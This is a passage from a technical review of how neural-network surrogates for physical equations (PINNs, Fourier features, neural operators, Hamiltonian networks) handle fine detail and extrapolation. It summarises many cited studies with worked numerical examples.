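Fourier features are the best-known remedy. Tancik and colleagues replaced the network's input coordinate v with a list of waves, cos(2πbv) and sin(2πbv), for many frequencies b. This makes the kernel's eigenvalues fall more slowly, and the spread of the chosen frequencies determines how high a frequency the network can learn quickly. They trained networks to reproduce photographs from a quarter of the pixels and tested them on the rest. Fourier features raised the average quality score from 19.3 to 25.6 decibels,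 roughly halving the typical pixel error.

The spread of frequencies has to suit the target, because the network still misses fine detail if the spread is too narrow and adds false ripples between the training points if it is too wide. In one experiment on 32 sample points, widening the spread always lowered the training error, but the test error fell and then rose. Letting gradient descent adjust the frequencies didn't help, because they hardly moved from their starting values. The method also suits inputs with few dimensions, since the number of waves needed to cover the relevant frequencies grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Operator-informed initialization for Fourier features physics-informed neural networks* (2026) proposes matching the starting frequencies to the equation's own spectrum. That requires knowing the relevant range beforehand, and Duraisamy argues that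 no fixed choice can suit a flow whose spectrum is broad and keeps changing.

Fourier features can also make extrapolation worse. If every b is a whole number, the waves have the same values at v = 0.3 and v = 1.3, so the network must give the same output at both. A network trained on the cooling rod from 0 to 1 minute would then repeat its predictions for the first minute in the second, however well it had fitted the first.

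### How an equation in the loss can reverse the bias

The derivatives in a PINN's loss change the weight of each frequency. The second derivative of sin(2πkx) is −(2πk)²·sin(2πkx), so the residual of Poisson's equation scales an error in mode k in proportion to k², and the squared loss weights the squared error in proportion to k⁴. This pushes training towards high frequencies, against the network's preference for low ones.

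He and colleagues measured which effect wins. They used a function with several clusters of ripples and trained four-layer networks either to fit it directly or to find it as the solution of Poisson's equation. After 2,000 passes, the relative errors were:

| Task | Cubed ReLU activation | Scaled sine activation |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the function directly | 60% (low frequencies first) | 7% (almost no bias) |
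| Solve Poisson's equation as a PINN | 19% (high frequencies slightly first) | 183% (high frequencies first) |

With the cubed ReLU, the two effects nearly cancelled, and the PINN did better than the direct fit. With the sine activation, the network had too little bias to offset the equation's, so it learned the ripples but got the broad shape badly wrong. Of the four networks, it was the best at direct fitting and the worst at solving the equation. Advice about spectral bias from image fitting therefore doesn't automatically apply to PINNs. To approximately undo the extra weight on high frequencies, He and colleagues smooth the residual with an integral operator before squaring it.

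### When missing detail does no harm

Some equations suppress fine detail themselves. Over a given time, the heat equation multiplies a slow wave's height by some factor, and multiplies the height of a wave with k times the frequency by that factor raised to the power k². By the time a single arch of temperature has lost a tenth of its height, a wave ten times finer has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of its original height. A network that never learns the fine wave loses almost no accuracy. Poisson's equation has a milder effect. It divides each wave in the source by a number proportional to k², so of two equally tall waves in the source, one ten times finer is a hundred times smaller in the solution.

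Duraisamy calls such cases "sweet spots" and includes short forecasts from smooth starting states among them, because a flow needs time to develop fine structure. His main example is medium-range weather forecasting. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model. Its grid cells are about 25 km across, which already smooths the atmosphere heavily. A ten-day forecast lasts only three to five times as long as a small error takes to double, and the usual score, root-mean-square error, depends mostly on large-scale patterns. Duraisamy considers the forecasts useful and skilful, but he argues that their success is weak evidence about harder systems. In a rotating detonation engine, where a combustion wave circles a ring-shaped chamber, an operating period lasts roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as long as the corresponding error-growth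 time.

In other systems the fine waves persist. An ideal wave equation preserves the amplitude of every frequency, and turbulence continually produces small swirls from large ones. Missing detail also matters more for quantities that depend on gradients, such as friction and heat flow. Suppose the true profile is sin(2πx) + 0.01·sin(100πx), and a network captures only the first wave. Its error is 1%. But differentiating multiplies each wave's amplitude by a factor proportional to its frequency, so the slope of the second wave is half as large as that of the first, and the error in the slope is 45%.

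In *Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD* (2026), a DeepONet trained on flow in a nuclear plant's steam generator predicted the time-averaged flow but missed the oscillations it was supposed to reproduce. The paper attributes this to spectral bias. Another possible cause is that the inputs don't determine the timing of the oscillations, in which case training on squared error would favour the average however quickly the network could learn high frequencies.

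The two causes call for different remedies. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers*, added a module that repeatedly corrects a trained operator's output, with a training penalty that puts increasing weight on high frequencies. On a simulation of active matter (fluids full of self-propelled particles), this left 28–36% of the original error at low frequencies and about 2% at high ones, so most of the missing detail must have been recoverable from the input. When the detail can't be recovered from the input, the information has to come from elsewhere. *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations* (2026) restored the high frequencies in simulated elastic waves by combining a surrogate with sensor readings from 2% or 5% of the locations.

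### Fine detail in long rollouts

A surrogate can also produce too much fine detail. Duraisamy ran an FNO on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and compared its energy in each range of wavenumbers with that of the true solution. In three runs, the average error was between 7% and 53% for wavenumbers up to 15. For wavenumbers of 64 and above, it was at least tens of millions of times the true energy. The true solution has almost no energy there, and the FNO left a small constant residue that never died away. Dividing by the near-zero true energy makes the error look more serious than it is, but the residue also distorted statistics of the flow.

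In a test on three-dimensional turbulence, a U-Net's errors at the smallest scales spoiled the statistics of the flow but did not determine when its rollouts failed. *Staying on the Attractor* (Dai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found that these errors reached 304% of the signal. Spectral bias is only one cause, since the smallest scales also hold so little energy that they barely affect the squared error. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on a few hundred extra states unlike any in the original data, each paired with its correct future. The median time before a rollout failed rose from 21 steps to 721, although they kept the same type of loss and nothing in the method addressed the small-scale deficit.

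The network's response to deviations from realistic states did matter. In the true flow, viscosity shrinks a random fine-scale disturbance to 42% of its original size in one step, but the U-Net left it at 104% of its original size. The training data contained hardly any such disturbances, so the network never had to learn the damping. This is a different problem from a preference for low frequencies, which slows the learning of waves that are present in the data.

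### An exact error formula for Poisson's equation

*Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) derives an exact formula for how such gaps turn into error for Poisson's equation on a domain without edges, such as a square whose opposite sides are joined. On this domain, the equation's differential operator multiplies each mode φᵢ by a number λᵢ. These numbers grow with frequency, unlike the kernel eigenvalues above, which shrink.

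The source can be written as a sum of modes with amplitudes fᵢ. Solving the equation divides each amplitude by λᵢ, so the true solution has amplitudes fᵢ/λᵢ. Dong and Cheng's model is a filter that multiplies each mode of the source by a learned number h(λᵢ), so its answer has amplitudes h(λᵢ)·fᵢ. The error in mode i is therefore (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))·fᵢ.

They measure the total by its energy, the squared size of the error's gradient. The gradient of mode φᵢ has squared size λᵢ, and the gradients of different modes don't overlap, so the contributions simply add up:

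squared energy error = Σᵢ λᵢ · (1/λᵢ − h(λᵢ))² · |fᵢ|²

The first two factors depend only on the equation and the trained model. The last is the spectrum of the input. A shift in the inputs changes the error by changing the weight on each of the model's mistakes, as an example with two modes shows:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct multiplier, 1/λ | 1 | 0.01 |
| Learned multiplier, h | 0.99 | 0.05 |
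| Mismatch, λ(1/λ − h)² | 0.0001 | 0.16 |

An input with amplitudes 1 and 0.01 gives a squared error of 0.0001 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.0001 = 0.000116, or an error of 0.011. Swapping the amplitudes to 0.01 and 1 keeps the input the same size but raises the same model's error to 0.40. Relative to the gradient of the true solution, the error rises from about 1% to about 400%, because the correct answer to the second input is small.

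This may explain why the FNO's error on Poisson's equation grew elevenfold when its input was slightly disturbed, even though the equation smooths out disturbances. A surrogate benefits from this smoothing only if it has learned to reproduce it. If the training inputs contain little high-frequency content, multiplying high frequencies by 0.05 instead of the correct 0.01 barely increases the training error. An FNO is nonlinear and isn't a simple filter, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly.

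Dong and Cheng derive three diagnostics from the formula. Each summarizes the square root of the mismatch over the training band, the range of frequencies present in training. The first is the maximum, the second is the root mean square, and the third is the root mean square weighted by the spectrum of the particular input. In the two-mode example, the first two are 0.40 and 0.28 for any input, but the third is 0.011 for the first input and 0.40 for the second.

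In a test of the approach, a filter was trained on sources with wavenumbers up to 12 and then given sources that also contained wavenumbers up to 28. The filter's error had a correlation of only 0.31 with the predictor based on the training band, but 0.94 with the amount of input outside that band. Using both predictors together was hardly better than using the amount of out-of-band input alone. For this kind of shift, a user could flag risky inputs just by measuring how much of their content lies at frequencies the model never trained on.

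In another test, all inputs stayed inside the band but had more energy at its low or high end. The third diagnostic multiplied by the size of the input had a correlation of 1.000 with the error. This isn't independent evidence, because the product equals the error by definition when an input has nothing outside the band. The test mainly confirms that the code matches the algebra.

The formula applies only to a linear equation with known modes and a model that treats each mode separately. In turbulence, waves interact and pass energy to one another, so the error doesn't split up by mode. Dong and Cheng's diagnostics also require the correct multiplier 1/λᵢ, and anyone who has that can solve the equation exactly without a network. This limits the advantage they stress, which is that the diagnostics need no true solutions for comparison. The measure of out-of-band content requires only the input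 and a record of the training frequencies, not the multiplier.

### Failures that don't involve fine detail

When Shikhman raised a plate's boundary values, the FNO only had to add a constant to its answer, but its error grew. A constant is the lowest-frequency mode (k = 0), so spectral bias should make it the easiest to learn. The training data included constants, but not such large ones. The kernel account describes how quickly a network fits its training data, and a mode's low spatial frequency gives no reason to expect the right response when its amplitude is outside the training range.

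Spectral bias also doesn't explain some differences between equations. *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that a DeepONet's branch net fitted low-frequency components well and underfitted high-frequency ones, as expected from spectral bias. But the DeepONet also overfitted the advection–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads, more than the other equations tested. The paper concludes that spectral bias can't explain this difference.

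Where data are missing, a preference for low frequencies does influence which rule a network learns. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on points with a gap between them, and it filled the gap with a slow wave instead of a more direct curve, which would have contained some high frequencies that the network learns later. The slow wave is right only if the true function also varies slowly in the gap. PINNs, which also train on the equation, often fail at times later than those in training, but Fesser and colleagues found that high frequencies in the solution are not the cause.

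## Does training on the equation itself make a network extrapolate?

In experiments, PINNs predict times after the training period well for some equations and badly for others, even when their error inside that period is close to zero. A PINN trains on the equation as well as on data, and the equation still holds at later times. The heat equation, for example, holds in the tenth minute of cooling just as it does in the first. *VERaiPHY* (2026) says that PINNs can in principle extrapolate because the equation is in their loss, while purely data-driven models generally can't, but that users should always validate the results.

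### A law that applies only at sampled points

A PINN's loss penalises the equation residual only at sampled points, and all of those points lie inside the training period. For the rod that starts with a single arch of temperature and has its ends in ice water, we can choose units in which the exact solution is e^(−t)·sin(πx). Training covers t from 0 to 0.5. Now consider a function that equals the exact solution up to t = 0.5 and afterwards adds

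c · (t − 0.5)³ · sin(πx)

The function's loss is zero for every value of c, because it violates the heat equation only where there are no sampled points. With c = 8, the middle of the rod reaches 1.37 at t = 1, which is hotter than at the start, while the correct value is 0.37. A network with smooth activations can't copy this function exactly, but it can approximate it as closely as we like.

Unlike the choice between the two polynomials, this one has a known answer, because the equation, the starting temperature and the conditions at the ends determine the temperature at all later times. The designer knows all three, but the loss applies them only to the training period. Sampling points from the later period too would fix this, but it would require a new training run, and the later period would no longer count as extrapolation.

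### When training fails inside the range

Even with sampled points everywhere, a PINN may not find the solution. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, showed this with the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β · ∂u/∂x = 0, which moves a profile sideways at speed β without changing its shape. A starting profile of sin(x) simply becomes sin(x − βt). They trained a network with four layers of 50 units on points from the whole period, so the test involved no extrapolation. The relative errors were:

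| Speed β | Standard training | Curriculum training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

Curriculum training starts with a slow wave, which is easy to learn, then uses the resulting weights to start training on a slightly faster one. The same network then reached an error of 2% at β = 30, so standard training didn't fail because the network lacked capacity. Another remedy was to train on one short time segment after another, using the final prediction for each segment as the initial condition for the next. On an equation that combines diffusion with a chemical reaction, this cut the error from 94% to about 2% with the same total number of sampled points.

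Krishnapriyan and colleagues blamed the optimization. They argued that the derivatives in the residual make the loss so uneven that the optimizer gets stuck in a poor local minimum. Giving the residual less weight made the loss smoother, but the solutions then violated the equation.

Later work supports the first half of this diagnosis and revises the second. In *FP64 is All You Need*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a wider network at β = 50. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, it failed from each of 2,000 random starting points, with a typical error of 69%. In 64-bit arithmetic, the error was 0.6%. They also continued training a failed run in 64-bit arithmetic. The loss kept falling without rising first, and the error dropped steeply, so the failed network was not trapped behind a barrier. They argue that L-BFGS, a popular optimizer for PINNs, stops when its updates become very small,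 and that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic makes it stop too early. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic also eliminated the failures in three other standard problem cases.

The failed runs are also a warning about the loss as a measure of success. On the convection equation, the loss was only 0.013 when the error was 69%. An equation usually has many solutions, and a completely flat profile satisfies this one exactly. Only the initial condition rules it out, and the penalty for violating that condition applies only at t = 0. (Some failures were easier to spot: on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes a mixture separating into two phases, the failed runs stopped at a loss of about 0.47.)

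### Four equations at later times

Fesser and colleagues trained PINNs on four equations for t from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to t = 1. Inside the training period the error was close to zero in all four cases, so a stalled optimizer is an unlikely explanation for the errors beyond it. After t = 0.5, the networks stayed near the true solution for a diffusion equation and a diffusion–reaction equation but went badly wrong on Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation. In a later version of the paper, the average relative error beyond the training period was 3.8% for diffusion–reaction and 38% for Burgers' equation.

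In all four cases, the error grew exponentially as soon as t passed 0.5. For the two diffusion equations, the error started so low that the predictions were still good at t = 1, but that is weak evidence that they would be good at t = 10.

Once a network had fitted the training period, adding layers, units or sampled points, or training for longer, made no difference to its error outside that period. The invented solution above, for instance, has zero loss however densely we sample the first half of the period.

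Researchers had suspected that spectral bias was to blame, since it might make a network's predictions flatten out beyond the training period. Fesser and colleagues split the errors by frequency and found that most of the error was in the low frequencies, partly because those waves have larger amplitudes. They also tested networks with Fourier features, which did no better on Burgers' equation. Their errors beyond the training period were 54% to 80%, compared with 53% for a standard PINN.

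The most direct test used an equation whose exact solution is

e^(−t) · (sin(x) + sin(2x)/2 + … + sin(Kx)/K)

Raising K only adds finer waves. PINNs still extrapolated well as K rose to 20, although the higher values required larger networks in the first version of the study. High frequencies alone therefore don't cause the failure.

Failure did coincide with a change in the mix of frequencies over time. Fesser and colleagues measure this change by scaling the amplitudes at each moment to sum to 1, then adding up the differences between the running totals at two moments to get a distance. If two waves have amplitudes of 1 and 0.5 and both amplitudes halve, the scaled amplitudes stay at 2/3 and 1/3, so the distance is zero. If only the first wave's amplitude halves, both scaled amplitudes become 1/2 and the distance is 1/6. The distance was zero for the two diffusion equations and clearly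 above zero for the other two. In Burgers' equation, for example, the sharp front requires higher-frequency waves than the smooth starting profile.

The later version of the paper varied the coefficients of Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation to get 50 variants of each, and the variants with larger spectral shifts had larger errors. The pattern also held for two harder problems. A three-dimensional flow without a spectral shift had errors of about 1%, while for the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, which has a shift, errors reached 94% in one part of the solution and 427% in the other.

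This explanation has two limits. Computing the shift requires the true solution at later times, so users without that solution can't use the shift as a warning. The diffusion examples are also unusually easy. Both include a source term chosen so that every wave shrinks at the same rate, and the network only has to continue a single decay curve. Without such a source, fine waves fade faster than coarse ones, so the spectrum shifts if the rod starts with several waves. The good results therefore don't show that PINNs extrapolate diffusion in general.

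Fesser and colleagues also tried transfer learning. They first trained one network on Burgers' equation at three viscosities, then froze all but its last layer and trained that layer on a fourth viscosity for t up to 0.5. They did the same with variants of the diffusion–reaction equation. The errors for t between 0.5 and 1 were:

| First stage of training | Burgers' equation | Diffusion–reaction |
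|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 3.8% |
| Related equations, t up to 0.5 | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| Related equations, t up to 1 | 7.2% | 4.3% |

The largest reported reduction, 82%, comes from the last row, where the network had already trained on closely related solutions at the later times and the new viscosity lay between two of the earlier ones. The 51% reduction in the middle row is therefore better evidence of extrapolation in time. However, transfer also made the networks less accurate inside the training period, and it brought no clear benefit where the spectrum didn't shift.

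### Recent tests in time and in parameters

Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that accuracy inside the training period doesn't carry over to later times, but they weaken the claim that a network's design is irrelevant. In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) trained PINNs on times up to t = 0.5 and tested them between t = 0.8 and t = 1. On the Allen–Cahn equation, the error varied between 16% and 23% when they changed only the activation function in the last layer. Fesser and colleagues had compared only two activation functions.

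Combining a better activation function with retraining cut errors by about 40% on average over three equations, for example from 20% to 12% on Allen–Cahn. The retraining used 80 sampled points with large residuals, all from t between 0.5 and 0.8, so part of the gain comes from extending the training period toward the test period. The researchers also used the known solution from t = 0.5 to 0.8 to decide when to stop the initial training, which a user who didn't know the solution couldn't do.

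It also matters whether a network extrapolates forward or backward in time. Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, studied a metre-long rod that suddenly becomes hot at one end. In their units, the training data run from about 100 to 900 seconds after the change. Standard networks fitted this period well, but their errors rose substantially when predicting earlier times. Diffusion smooths errors away over time, so tracing it backward amplifies them. Over 100 seconds backward, an error shaped like the slowest wave grows by 1%, while one with 30 times the frequency grows about 7,000-fold. Yadav and colleagues report accurate extrapolation after several physics-based changes to the networks. However, their procedure compares each new prediction with the exact solution and adjusts its settings before going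 further, so it doesn't test how the networks would do without that solution.

New parameters are difficult for similar reasons. A parameterized PINN takes the equation's coefficients as extra inputs, so one network covers a family of equations, but its training still samples only a limited range of coefficients. *Acceleration of Modelling with Physics Informed Learning* (2026), a review focused on electrochemical devices, likewise concludes that DeepONets with an equation in the loss work well on new inputs from the training distribution but become unreliable for parameters outside it. On this account, they have learned a mapping that is valid near the training cases rather than the general law.

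Users therefore often retrain such a network for each new coefficient. *Manifold-Orthogonal Dual-spectrum Extrapolation for Parameterized Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liang and Gao, 2026) examines a way to do this with little compute, which breaks each layer's weights into fixed patterns and adjusts only their strengths. This method failed on the convection equation at β = 30. Liang and Gao argue that a faster wave requires new combinations of the patterns, which changing their strengths can't produce. If they are right, training on the correct equation for the new case helps little, because the network can't change enough to satisfy it.

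### Penalties and guarantees

A rule can also be part of the network's structure, so that the output obeys it whatever the weights are. Poudel, Kadeethum and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions*, compared the two approaches on a rod with a constant heat source, which settles into a fixed temperature profile. They wrote the prediction as

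u(x, t) = s(x) + f(t) · g(x, t)

Here s is the final profile obtained from a first stage of training, g is a network with bounded output, and f is a chosen function of time. If f shrinks to zero, the prediction must approach s, even at times not covered in training.

The networks were trained on t up to 0.5 and run to t = 5, ten times as far. The error of a standard PINN kept growing. With f(t) = e^(−λt), the predictions stayed close to the true solution and converged to the final profile. The learned value of λ was 0.986, almost exactly the true decay rate of the slowest-decaying wave, 0.987.

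Another version used f(t) = 1. It contained the same correct final profile, and training penalised the same violations of the heat equation, but nothing forced the second term to vanish. Its error grew steadily, much like the standard PINN's. Including the correct profile was not enough, because the network's structure didn't force the prediction to follow it.

Training an agent with rewards resembles the penalty approach. The delivery robot's reward was correct, but it applied only in the training buildings.

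Building a property into a network guarantees only that property. Poudel and colleagues also tried functions f that shrink more slowly or oscillate as they shrink. Those predictions also reached the right final profile, but they were less accurate before then, because the structure fixes only the final profile and the network must learn the earlier behavior from training. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues built the initial and boundary conditions of the Allen–Cahn equation into their networks, so the predictions always satisfied both exactly. The version with a standard activation still had an error of 20%, because the equation itself was enforced only through a penalty during training.

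Berkeley Lab describes a later method by Négiar, Mahoney and Krishnapriyan that enforces the equation anew for each problem. The network learns a set of basic functions, and a final layer then solves for the combination of them that best satisfies the equation. Krishnapriyan says that this gave lower errors and converged much faster than the penalty approach. The equation now constrains the solution to each new problem as well as to the training cases, but the solution is still limited to combinations of the functions that the network learned.

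Designers can build a rule into a network only if they know it in a usable form. The method of Poudel and colleagues works only for systems that settle into a final profile, and if someone supplies the wrong profile, the network will converge to it just as reliably. Designers often know conservation laws and symmetries in advance, even when they can't write down the solution.

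## What makes some surrogates extrapolate well?

A surrogate extrapolates well when its predictions keep following the true solution beyond the training data. In a plain network, the activation function and the training algorithm largely determine how predictions continue there, and neither has anything to do with the physics. Methods that extrapolate better add information about the target, either in the network's design or when the network is applied to a new case.

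### What plain networks do far from the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that ReLU networks soon become linear outside the training range. They proved that the predictions of a very wide two-layer network approach a straight line along any direction from the origin. In experiments with other depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the range almost perfectly (R² above 0.99).

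As an idealized example, suppose a network learns y = x² perfectly between −1 and 1, then continues past x = 1 in a straight line with the slope it had there, which is 2. At x = 3 it predicts 1 + 2 · 2 = 5, but the true value is 9. At x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100.

This behaviour gives the right answer if the true function is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin. The networks made much larger errors, even on linear functions, when one input was constant throughout training or took only positive values.

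Networks with activations that flatten out, such as tanh or sigmoid, extrapolate differently. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, show that the outputs of these networks converge exponentially to a constant as the inputs go to infinity. The paper's summary says this happens at the border of the training range, but the formal result covers only the limit, so the flattening may begin well beyond the border. A constant is the right long-term prediction for a rod cooling in ice water only if that constant is zero.

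Networks with high-dimensional inputs can also extrapolate to a constant. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight image and text datasets. As the test inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For squared error, that is the average of the training answers.

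Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's inner layers. The weights respond mainly to the few patterns common in training. An unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output depends increasingly on the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. In trained networks, the bias terms alone produce an output close to the best constant guess. Adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the network, are an exception.

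Designers can use this drift by choosing a loss for which the best constant guess leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the constant guess favours abstaining. The trained models did tend to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

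The two results apply to different shifts. Xu and colleagues describe what happens as an input moves ever farther from the training data in one direction, such as a diffusivity of 8 after training on values from 1 to 5. Kang and colleagues study inputs with unfamiliar content, and their theoretical analysis limits the inputs' size. A surrogate given a starting profile with a new shape is closer to their case, but they didn't test surrogates.

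### Building in the right structure

Xu and colleagues also found that networks extrapolate well if their design already contains the nonlinear part of the task, so that they only have to learn a linear part. They tested this on the motion of several bodies under gravity, where the force between two bodies depends nonlinearly on their distance. Graph neural networks, which pass information between connected objects, extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances when they received only masses, positions and velocities.

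The researchers then gave the network an extra input for each pair of bodies:

mass of the other body · (difference in position) / (distance)³

The acceleration is the sum of these inputs times a constant, so the remaining task is linear. The extra inputs add no new information, since they can be calculated from the old ones. They greatly improved extrapolation but made less difference inside the training range, so an ordinary test on held-out data could have missed most of their value.

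Symmetry is another kind of structure. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (2020) points out that laws discovered on Earth make precise predictions about distant galaxies because they don't change with position, direction or time. A network is equivariant if a certain change to its input always produces the matching change in its output. The constant shift that Shikhman's FNO failed to learn on the plate is such a symmetry. A designer could subtract the average edge value before running the network and add it back to the output. The network would then receive the same input before and after the shift, so its error wouldn't grow.

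Structure that doesn't suit the target can make extrapolation worse. Dakhmouche and Gorji replaced a standard sigmoid network with a sum of subnetworks of different depths. The mean squared errors outside the training range were:

| True function | Standard network | Sum of subnetworks |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| Tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The tanh curve is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, so the standard network already had the right shape. The more varied design quadrupled the error. Xu and colleagues likewise found that tanh networks trained on a wide enough range extrapolated tanh functions well, but not other functions. A designer who doesn't know the right shape can mix several activation functions and let training select among them. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports that this improved extrapolation on polynomials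 and simple laws of motion.

### Conservation laws, and what happens when they don't hold

A Hamiltonian neural network builds in a conservation law. Its only output is a single number H, which plays the role of the system's energy, for each combination of positions q and momenta p. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Hamilton's equations keep H constant along every predicted path, whatever the network has learned. Networks that use these equations predict pendulums and similar systems much better than networks that learn the rates of change directly, and researchers usually attributed this to the conservation of energy.

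Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, using rollouts 20 times as long as those in training. For a given prediction error, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than unconstrained networks. A Hamiltonian network conserves its own learned H, which can differ from the true energy even when the network fits the data well. Penalising an ordinary network for departing from Hamiltonian structure didn't help either.

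Most of the Hamiltonian network's benefit came from a simpler assumption, that forces change velocity and velocity changes position. When Gruver and colleagues built this assumption into an ordinary network, so that it only had to learn the acceleration, it matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. The Hamiltonian network still did better when the data described a pendulum by its angles, because the energy is then a much simpler function to learn than the acceleration.

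Unlike the conservation law, the simpler assumption also holds for systems with friction. Hamiltonian networks without a friction term fitted data from damped systems poorly.

An idealized pendulum shows how such a mistake can grow. The pendulum loses 2% of its energy on every swing, and a model that conserves energy is trained on the first five. The true amplitude falls from 1 to 0.951 over those swings, so a constant prediction of 0.975 is off by at most about 2.6%. After 100 swings, the true amplitude is √(0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.36, but the model still predicts 0.975. That is 2.7 times too large, though the predicted oscillation looks steady and gives no sign of the error. More training on the same five swings can't fix this, because the model conserves energy whatever its weights are.

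### Recovering the equation

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. One popular version, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), starts from a list of candidate terms and looks for the few needed. For the rod, the list might contain u, u², ∂u/∂x and ∂²u/∂x². If the method keeps only the last term, with a coefficient of 2, it has recovered the heat equation for a metal with α = 2. A standard solver can then solve this equation for any starting temperature and any length of time.

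Researchers can also extract a formula from a trained network. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer et al., 2020) did this with a graph neural network trained on dark matter simulations. The formula was more accurate than the network on data outside the training distribution.

Choosing a list of candidate terms builds in the assumption that the list contains the terms the formula needs. For example, a hot surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Suppose all the data lie between 300 and 320 kelvin, and the list contains the temperature but not its fourth power. A straight line tangent to the true curve at 310 kelvin is accurate to within 1% over that range. But at 600 kelvin the surface radiates 14 times as much heat as at 310, while the line gives less than 5 times as much, so a short formula that fits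 the data is wrong by a factor of about three.

Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, argues that only models capable of finding the underlying mechanism can generalize. The paper compares four ways of modelling a physical system:

- calibrating the constants in a known equation
- selecting terms with SINDy
- using a network as the governing equation (a neural ODE)
- skipping the equation and learning a neural operator

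In each case, the result is a map from inputs, such as heat sources, to outputs, such as temperatures. Rowan assumes that the true map comes from a differential equation with a few simple terms, so it belongs to a small subset of all possible maps. A model that can't identify that equation may summarise the data well, but there is no reason to expect it to be accurate outside that data.

The argument depends on physical equations really being simple. Rowan takes this as an empirical fact, but acknowledges that scientists may also prefer simple equations because they are easier to work with. Rowan's definition of "simple" excludes, among other things, equations that nest nonlinear functions inside one another as the layers of a neural network do.

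Dakhmouche and Gorji make a related argument mathematically. They measure a function's complexity by the number of bits needed to write down a differential equation it satisfies. The Navier–Stokes equations are short, yet they describe both smooth and turbulent flow. The equation a tanh network satisfies can have an order as high as its number of hidden units, and it always allows constant solutions. Dakhmouche and Gorji conclude that a model needs structurally varied building blocks to extrapolate. However, their proof covers only models whose building blocks all obey one fixed linear equation, so it doesn't prove that ordinary networks can't extrapolate. Tanh networks as a family obey no such equation, since they can approximate any continuous function on an interval.

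### When smoothness is enough

A surrogate can sometimes extrapolate without recovering the equation. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) studies holomorphic targets, which are so smooth that they extend to complex-valued inputs. Exact values of such a function on even a short interval determine it everywhere else, but a finite set of data points does not. The two polynomials that agreed at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, are both holomorphic. The paper therefore also limits how large the function can become on the complex inputs, which excludes functions that match the data closely and then grow rapidly just outside its range.

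In their main setting, every input lies between −1 and 1 in training and between −ω and ω in testing. Let B measure how strongly the function depends on all its inputs together, and let ε measure how far the function extends into the complex numbers. For the error to shrink roughly in proportion to the number of training examples, the theorem requires

(ζ³ − 1) · B < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

The influence of successive inputs must also fall off fast enough. The factor ζ³ − 1 is 2.8 for a range 10% wider than in training (ω = 1.1), 7 for one 25% wider and 51 for one twice as wide, so doubling the range requires a ratio B/ε about 18 times smaller than widening it by 10% does. If the condition holds, enough data from inside the training range makes predictions outside it as accurate as desired.

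The theorem concerns the best fit within a family of networks built to imitate polynomials, and gradient descent on an ordinary network may not find anything similar. Adcock and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, training a fully connected network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and an FNO on a fluid flow. In both cases, error outside the training distribution kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than error inside it. These results count against the strongest reading of Rowan's argument, since neither network had to produce an equation.

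Surrogates also extrapolate better to smoother inputs than to rougher ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable extrapolation of deep neural operators informed by physics or sparse observations*, trained DeepONets on random input curves of one smoothness and tested them on others. The error stayed low for smoother curves but rose for rougher ones. Doubling the distance between the training and test distributions multiplied the error by roughly three to four. *Operator Learning for Consolidation* (2025), which models water pressure in compressed soil, found the same asymmetry. It suggests that the network is interpolating when it handles smoother curves, because they lie between the constant inputs and the random curves in its training data.

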